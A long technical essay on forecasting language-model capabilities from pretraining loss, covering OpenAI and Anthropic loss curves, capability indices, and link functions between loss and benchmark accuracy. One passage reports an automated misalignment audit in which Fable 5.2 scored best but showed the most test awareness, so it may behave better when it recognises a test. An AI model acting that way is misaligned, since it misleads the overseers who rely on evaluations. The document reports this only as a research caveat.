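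The long flat stretch before 2026 is more informative about step 2. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet its models improved greatly on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one scale. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that the ECI of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025.

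OpenAI's speed-up in capability therefore came more than a year before its speed-up in loss. The capability speed-up coincided with the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within the same few months, developers used more RL, had their models write reasoning tokens, and spent more compute on each answer. An index based on the benchmark WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such restricted conditions.

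On December 5, 2026, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation for why neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026 to match the break in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, summarises it. They hypothesise that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how well the finished model uses additional output tokens. Both indices let models write at length, so progress in either respect can raise a score.

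This could hide a break. Suppose that an index rises by 14 points in each of two years. In the first year, 2 points come from better prediction and 12 from better use of tokens. In the second, 9 come from better prediction and 5 from better use of tokens. Loss improves much faster in the second year, but the index rises in a straight line.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), an earlier OpenAI study, supports part of this explanation. It found that lower base-model perplexity improves what models can do without written reasoning. Base loss may therefore predict the answers a model gives immediately better than those it works out over thousands of tokens. But the hypothesis is hard to test with the published data, because an unmeasured second factor could explain almost any mismatch between loss and capability. METR describes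 its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. A direct test would compare OpenAI's models at a fixed number of output tokens and check whether their scores jump in 2026.

### Equal loss, different capability

Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he argues that it misses much of what RL adds.

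The table pairs losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. The values come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Company | Base loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
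| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL. Any link function from loss would predict nearly the same score for the two models, so it could not match both actual scores. GPT-4.5's base model predicts code better than o3's, but the finished model scores 12 points lower than o3, so a forecast from loss would even rank the two in the wrong order.

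Loss predicts AECI better among models with similar post-training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both predate the adoption of long written reasoning in OpenAI's main line, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Among the Claude models of 2026, AECI mostly rises as loss falls. An unreleased model from August 2026 with a loss of 0.238 scored 175.8, while Fable 5.2, with nearly the same loss, scored 179.4. That is a difference of 3.6 points, compared with 22 between GPT-4o and o3.

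These recent scores can't establish a link function, however. Anthropic also improved its post-training between models, so some of the 16-point rise from Fable 5 to the November model would probably have happened even if loss had stayed the same. The two companies' scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

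Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make loss look worse without weakening the finished model. According to 机器之心, ways to do this include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, and leaving the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer gives up little by raising it. Kaplan is concerned with limits on loss, but the same changes can mislead a forecaster even when nobody intends to deceive. For example, a new learning-rate schedule could change the target model's measured loss without changing its benchmark scores.

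His third objection is that a limit on loss would encourage developers to combine smaller base models with more RL. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. The loss at the end of pretraining would then be less informative about the finished model than it is now.

Kaplan still considers loss a much better indicator of capability than training compute. Algorithms have improved so quickly that developers need less compute to reach a given loss. Step 1, from compute to loss, therefore changes over time, as does step 2. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and in many cases far less. For comparison, 10^26 FLOPs is less than three times the compute used to train Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024. A compute-to-loss curve fitted to 2024 models would therefore greatly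 overestimate the loss of a 2026 model.

A stronger base model may also change how the finished model behaves. Anthropic ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour on four models that had entered post-training together. Lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so its score could be better partly because it behaves better when it recognises a test.

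### Why the two companies' losses are not comparable

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published losses can't be compared directly. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, explains that each company measures loss on its own code, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) adds that they use different units. This is why Claude 1, from March 2023, has a much lower published loss than GPT-6.2 Astra (0.313 against 0.761), even though it is clearly not the better model.

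Either difference could produce a large gap. Loss per byte is several times smaller than loss per token, and a repository full of repeated boilerplate has a lower loss floor than one full of unusual algorithms. Each company's models have also probably seen more code in that company's own style.

Both reports conclude that only the slopes or shapes of the curves are comparable, but the slope also depends on the units. A fall of 0.02 a year in loss per token becomes 0.005 a year in loss per byte if tokens average four bytes. The ratio between a curve's later slope and its earlier slope is safer to compare, since the units cancel. This ratio also stays the same on different text if the loss on one text is a linear function of the loss on the other, which is the case κ = 1 in the loss-to-loss law of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. If κ is not 1, the ratio depends on the text.

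By this measure, Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.031 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the internal model of November 2026, less than twice as fast. METR also judged the acceleration at Anthropic to be less clear, according to Techkoll. This is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

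### How fast the link drifts in open models

Models with downloadable weights make a better test, because an outsider can measure all their losses on the same text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this in November 2026 for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula to the finished models' ECI scores:

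ECI = a − b × (base log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The constant c measures how fast scores rise among models with equal base loss. Its estimated value was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI.

Ivanov then compared this drift of 6.9 points a year with overall progress. Over the same era, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. At a fixed base loss, open models therefore gained capability 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

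In a forecast, c is the error from using an old link function. If the models used to fit step 2 came out a year before the target, the forecast would be about 7 ECI points too low even if the loss prediction were perfect. Adding the release date to the formula corrects this only while post-training keeps improving at the same rate.

The choice of text had little effect on the result. Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous documents), all written after the models' training data ended, and the losses correlated strongly. This weakens another of Ord's objections to OpenAI's curve, that it might mainly reflect newer models' heavier training on code. The objection still stands in part, because OpenAI's own code may be a more specialised test and correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker.

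The estimate has several limits:

- Nineteen models are few, and models from the same developer are not independent. Restricting the analysis to a single developer could change the result considerably, although 52% stayed within the margin of error.
- The release date stands for everything that changed over time and doesn't show up in base loss. That includes better RL and longer reasoning, but also training on problems that resemble the benchmarks.
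- All 19 are reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the switch to reasoning itself. OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to o1 raised AECI by 15.5 points at the same loss, more than two years of Ivanov's drift if the two indices have similar scales.
- Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models, especially if developers could no longer lower loss and put all their effort into post-training.

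### The accuracy attainable after post-training

Another approach is to leave loss out and ask how well a finished model can do with a given amount of pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* answers this with about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and over 2,000 new ones. Many of the models share a base model but differ in post-training. The researchers, at Harvard and Stanford, did not fit the average score. They fitted a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should not exceed:

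attainable accuracy = b + h / (1 + exp(−(u + v × log₁₀ C)))

This is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, where b is its lower end, h is its height, and u and v set its position and steepness. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which puts the curve near the top of the data. The researchers chose the 98th percentile instead of the maximum so that a few outliers could not determine the boundary.

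They then checked whether the boundary holds over time. They divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. If it held, about 98% of the newer models would score at or below it.

| Benchmark | Attainable at 10^24 FLOPs | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | some early drift |
| BBH (hard BIG-bench tasks) | 70.0% | stable |
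| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56.3% | stable |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% | rising |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | stable |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 42.4% | stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, more newer models than expected exceeded the boundary, so developers were getting higher scores from the same pretraining compute.

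Being within 2 points is a weaker result than it sounds, because a boundary set far too high would have every model under it and still miss the 98% target by only 2 points. A constant that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, against 2.2 for the sigmoid. The researchers also scored how close the boundary was to the data, which penalises a boundary that is too high. On this measure, the sigmoid's error on newer models was about a fifth lower than the constant's. They tested only amounts of compute that both periods covered, so the results don't show how well the sigmoid extrapolates to larger models.

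The study also found that base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on the hardest MATH problems and on IFEval. A two-stage forecast for a base model should therefore predict the finished model's knowledge fairly well, but it can greatly underestimate the finished model's ability to do mathematics and follow instructions.

Base models with more compute also scored lower than ones with less fairly often, whereas the boundary for finished models rose consistently. The researchers conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its raw score. Part of the difference is statistical, because a boundary drawn from many models per compute level is smoother than the scores of individual base models. The boundary also reflects the best post-training in the sample, so a developer with an ordinary recipe should expect to score below it.

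The stable boundaries don't contradict Ivanov's drift. Each test covered only the next period, usually three months, and a drift of 6.9 ECI points a year would add up to less than 2 points in that time. The last of the four periods also ended in March 2025, when open reasoning models had just begun to appear, while all of Ivanov's models come from January 2025 or later.

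## The choice of curve between loss and accuracy

New data and post-training can change the relationship between loss and accuracy. But even for a base model trained with the ladder's recipe, a forecaster has to choose a formula for that relationship. Several formulas can fit a ladder almost equally well but give very different predicted accuracies for the target model.

### Five formulas

In the table, L is the loss and g is the chance level. The other letters are fitted constants, and the same letter can mean different things in different rows. In both sigmoids k is negative, as before.

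| Link function | Accuracy | Fitted constants | Very high loss | Loss near zero | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sigmoid | b + a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) | 4 | b | about a + b | Bhagia and colleagues |
| Sigmoid with fixed floor | g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) | 2 | chance level | about 100% | *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* |
| Exponential | 1 − ε + k · exp(−γL) | 3 | 1 − ε | 1 − ε + k, can exceed 100% | Gadre and colleagues |
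| Straight line above a threshold | w₀ + w₁L | 2 | falls below 0% | w₀, can exceed 100% | Chen and colleagues |
| Broken power law | 1 − a − b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f), where x = s/L | 6 | depends on the fit | usually 1 − a | Hu and colleagues |

The exponential and the straight line each resemble one part of a sigmoid. Write κ for the size of k. When the loss is well above the midpoint L₀, the sigmoid is approximately

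accuracy ≈ b + a · exp(κL₀) · exp(−κL)

which is the exponential link under other names. Around the midpoint a sigmoid is nearly straight. In the invented example from the start, a line touching the curve at its midpoint stays within 2 points of it over the middle half of the climb. Neither the exponential nor the line levels off as loss falls further. With the constants that Gadre and colleagues fitted for RedPajama, accuracy at zero loss would be 235%, although no model can get anywhere near zero loss on ordinary text.

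The broken power law is more flexible. Its input x rises as loss falls, and s is the median loss in the data. On logarithmic axes, the gap between the error rate and its limit a has one slope before the break at x = d and another after it. The parameter f sets how gradually the slope changes. Hu and colleagues fitted the curve to error instead of accuracy because the formula describes a positive quantity that shrinks. They also limited predictions to 0–100%.

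The two extra constants did not help much. With the true loss as input, the average error over the ten OLMES benchmarks was 3.53 points for the broken power law and 3.56 for the free sigmoid. The broken power law did better on four benchmarks, including HellaSwag (2.9 points against 4.0), and the sigmoid did better on the other six, including ARC-Easy (5.0 against 6.5).

A straight line and a sigmoid also performed about equally well when Krajewski and colleagues used them in two-stage forecasts, although the line's errors varied more.

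### What a close fit says about the curve

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, compared several transformations of loss directly. They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, varying the mixture of ten languages. They then fitted

accuracy = a · g(L) + b

where g is now the transformation and L is loss on ordinary text in the benchmark's language. The table gives the share of the variation in accuracy that each version explained on three English benchmarks. XWinograd asks what a pronoun refers to, and XStoryCloze asks which ending fits a story.

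| Benchmark | L | ln L | 1/L | exp(−L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| XWinograd | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| XStoryCloze | 94.7% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 93.6% |

Cao and colleagues chose exp(−L), the exponential link with γ fixed at 1, which can be interpreted as the typical probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. They describe it as consistently the best, but it only tied for first on HellaSwag and came last on XStoryCloze. The published p-values imply that each fit used only about seven models, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are not evidence for any of the four curves.

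Over a narrow range of losses, all four transformations are nearly straight lines, so they all fit. They diverge outside that range. The fitted HellaSwag curve is

accuracy = 9.8% + 403% × exp(−L)

The exponential gives an accuracy of 9.8% at very high loss, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and it passes 100% at a loss of 1.5. At a loss of 2.8 it gives 34%. A straight line with the same value and slope at that point predicts 49% at a loss of 2.2, while the exponential predicts 54%. A developer therefore learns more from holding out the largest ladder models and forecasting their accuracy than from comparing how closely the curves fit.

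### Why equal loss can mean different accuracy

All five formulas assume that accuracy depends only on loss. This may not hold for multiple-choice tests, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options, which task loss does not measure.

Three hypothetical models answer the same two four-option questions. Each cell gives the probability the model assigns to the right option, then the probability it assigns to the most probable wrong option.

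| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% / 20% | 40% / 20% | 0.92 | 100% |
| B | 80% / 10% | 20% / 60% | 0.92 | 50% |
| C | 40% / 50% | 40% / 50% | 0.92 | 0% |

Models A and C give the right options the same probabilities. Model A spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options and answers both questions correctly, while model C puts most of it on one wrong option and gets both wrong. Model B has the same average loss because an easy question offsets a hard one, but each question counts separately toward accuracy.

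At very low loss, this freedom disappears. An option with more than half of the probability always wins, so every lost question must have a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It follows that

accuracy ≥ 1 − L / 0.69

where L is the average loss on whole answers. At a loss of 0.07, accuracy must be at least 90%. At 0.92, the formula guarantees nothing.

Real forecasts fall far outside the guaranteed region. If a right answer is 20 bytes long and a model's loss on it is 0.5 bits per byte, the whole answer has probability 2^−10, or about one in a thousand. The model may still choose it, but only if every wrong option has a higher loss per byte.

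Schaeffer and colleagues explain that when probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was nearly as probable as the right answer. These effects don't simply average out over many questions, so the average probability of the wrong options is a poor predictor of how many questions a model answers correctly.

They also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. The probabilities of the wrong options might therefore be predictable too, but they could vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right option. A forecaster would need a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such trends can be extrapolated.

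The step from general loss to accuracy has the same weakness, and models can differ more at this step. On ARC-Easy, the sigmoid that Hu and colleagues fitted to many models overestimated the accuracy of a 150-million-parameter model and underestimated that of a one-billion-parameter model, even when they used the true losses as input.

Step 2 can still work when all the models share a recipe. Accuracy depends on the margin on each question, which is the gap between the log-probability of the right option and that of the most likely wrong one. If margins improve regularly as loss falls, accuracy will follow loss closely. That regularity is specific to a family of models, and a change of training data can end it.

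### Why the curve is usually S-shaped

Accuracy on a single question jumps from zero to one once the margin becomes positive. The curve for a benchmark is smooth because it averages over questions whose accuracy jumps at different losses.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with free-text answers, and a model solves each one as soon as its loss reaches a certain threshold:

| Loss | Questions newly solved | Accuracy |
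|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 100% |

Accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because most questions are of medium difficulty and only a few are very easy or very hard. The curve is steep if the thresholds lie close together and shallow if they are spread out. On a multiple-choice test, guesses on unsolved questions raise the lower end of the curve to about chance level.

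The same reasoning shows when a sigmoid will fail. The sigmoid in the table of formulas is symmetrical, so it fits only benchmarks with about as many hard questions as easy ones. A benchmark with a few easy questions and a long tail of hard ones produces a lopsided curve. If half the questions are easy and half are very hard, the curve has a flat part in the middle, and a forecaster whose ladder ends there could mistake it for the ceiling.

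Krajewski and colleagues also argue that the trend depends heavily on which questions a benchmark contains. In their MMLU results, accuracy on the sociology questions explained 99% of the variation in the models' overall scores, while accuracy on global facts explained 24% and accuracy on professional law explained none. One likely reason is that the models were still guessing on the law questions. Krajewski and colleagues did not derive their own formula from a distribution of difficulty and leave that problem open.

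### Why small models can't determine the ceiling

In the invented example at the start, a ladder that ended near chance could not show where the curve levels off. A ladder that reaches an accuracy of almost 40% may not show it either. The true curve in that example is

accuracy = 25 + 75 / (1 + exp(10(L − 0.80)))

which levels off at 100%. Compare it with

accuracy = 25 + 45 / (1 + exp(10.85(L − 0.874)))

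which levels off at 70%. The table uses the same invented relationship between compute and loss as before.

| Loss | Compute (FLOPs) | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 70% | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 10^20 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 0.0 |
| 1.00 | 6 × 10^20 | 33.9% | 34.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 2 × 10^21 | 38.7% | 38.7% | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 2 × 10^22 | 53.3% | 50.4% | 2.9 |
| 0.74 | 10^24 | 73.4% | 61.5% | 11.9 |

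For losses from 0.95 to 1.10, the two curves differ by at most about 0.2 points. If each score has a point of random noise, a forecaster would need about 100 independent scores at a loss of 1.00 to reduce the standard error to half of that difference. Extra checkpoints from the same runs would help less because their errors are correlated. Yet at a loss of 0.74, the two forecasts differ by 12 points.

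This happens because, in the approximation for high loss, the height of the rise, a, and the midpoint, L₀, appear only in the product a · exp(κL₀). A tall curve that rises late and a short curve that rises early can have the same product, so data at high loss can't distinguish them. In this example the two curves also differ slightly in steepness, which keeps them close up to a slightly higher accuracy.

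The same problem appears in real fits. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the broken power law to accuracy as a function of compute, using all their models trained at 20 tokens per parameter. The fitted curve for GSM8K levels off at 152%, which is impossible. The one for ARC-Challenge levels off at 59%, although Llama 3 70B scores 69% in ranked classification. Such a curve can describe the models it was fitted to, but its ceiling does not estimate what larger models could achieve.

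### Fixing the floor and the ceiling

A forecaster can reduce the problem by setting the floor and the ceiling before fitting. The floor is worth measuring, and doing so with tiny models takes little compute. In the example, accuracy at a loss of 1.10 is only 3.6 points above the floor. On ARC-Easy, tiny models score about 29% instead of the expected 25%, so assuming 25% would introduce an error of about 4 points, which is larger than the 3.6-point rise.

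The ceiling is harder to estimate, because no small model's accuracy comes near it. Fixing it at 100% adds little error if the true ceiling is slightly lower. In the example, if a curve with its ceiling fixed at 100% matched the true curve at losses of 0.95 and 1.10, its forecast at a loss of 0.74 would be only 1.5 percentage points too high for a true ceiling of 95%, but 12 points too high for a true ceiling of 70%.

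*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* fixes the curve's floor at chance and its ceiling at 100%, and fits only the steepness and the midpoint. It uses checkpoints from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters to forecast the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The extrapolation is short because, at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs only 2.25 times the compute of the 1-billion-parameter one.

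The forecast depended heavily on how much weight the fit gave to one measured score at a reference size. For the developers' own dataset, the ordinary fit gave 66.2%, but when they gave that score extra weight, the forecast fell to 56.4%. For the rival dataset, DCLM, it fell from 64.7% to 54.1%. With only two free constants, the curve apparently could not match both the checkpoints and the reference score.

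The lower forecasts are more believable, because a 1-billion-parameter model in one of the pipeline's tests averaged about 54%. The developers did not train the 1.5-billion-parameter models, so the forecasts' error is unknown. The purpose of the exercise was to rank the two datasets, and both versions of the fit ranked them in the same order. The developers warn that forecasts may be less accurate when they extend more than two or three times beyond the fitted range, but they also extend the forecast to 7 billion parameters.

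### Adding points at the upper end

Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy instead of fixing the ceiling. In practice, this has almost the same effect. Suppose a forecaster adds the artificial point to 1,400 noise-free points from the 100% curve, spread over losses from 0.95 to 1.10. In a least-squares fit, the 70% curve would have a total squared error of about 25 on the 1,400 points and 900 on the artificial one, so that one point would decide the ceiling. The Huber loss that Bhagia and colleagues used in step 1 would reduce this imbalance but not remove it.

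A curve can pass through the artificial point and still be wrong at the losses that real models reach. For example, a benchmark's accuracy might stay near 70% over a wide range of realistic losses and rise only when the loss is almost zero, which a single sigmoid cannot represent.

Meta and Marin instead used outside models, which supply measured points. In the example, one outside model at a loss of 0.74 would easily distinguish the two curves if it lay on the ladder's curve. But if its family needed a loss 0.07 lower than the ladder's to reach the same accuracy, the model would score 61% even if the ceiling were 100%, and the forecaster would wrongly choose the 70% curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured a larger average shift of 0.11 bits per byte after a change of training data, although they measured it in task loss at equal general loss. It is safer to use several outside families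 and check whether they agree.

Training a larger ladder model requires the fewest assumptions. In the example, the two curves' predictions would differ by almost 3 points for a model trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, about 2% of the target's compute. That difference is large enough to detect despite one point of noise. The model would also share the target's data and recipe.

### Label errors and the true ceiling

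Some questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so even a perfect model would not score 100%. Wrong keys also change the shape of the curve, because accuracy on those questions falls as models improve. On a four-option question with a wrong key, a weak model scores about 25% by guessing, while a strong model chooses the correct answer and is marked wrong.

Krajewski and colleagues added a ceiling to their one-step law and got fitted values of 94.7% for LAMBADA, 91.2% for HellaSwag and 90.3% for PIQA. The last two are on a scale where guessing scores 0, so they correspond to about 93% and 95% of questions answered correctly. These values are plausible. For Winogrande the fit gave 77.6% on the same scale, which the researchers consider unlikely to be correct, because their models were still far from a perfect score. A fitted ceiling is thus most reliable when models in the ladder already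 score close to it, but forecasters need the ceiling least in that case.

Krajewski and colleagues recommend checking that a fitted ceiling agrees with the number of faulty questions. A developer could also count the faulty questions first and set the ceiling accordingly. If 5% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, checking 200 randomly chosen questions by hand would estimate that share with a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is precise enough for the example, where a 5-point error in the ceiling moved the forecast by only 1.5 points. Counting faulty questions can't rule out other causes of a low ceiling, such as training data that contains almost no mathematics.
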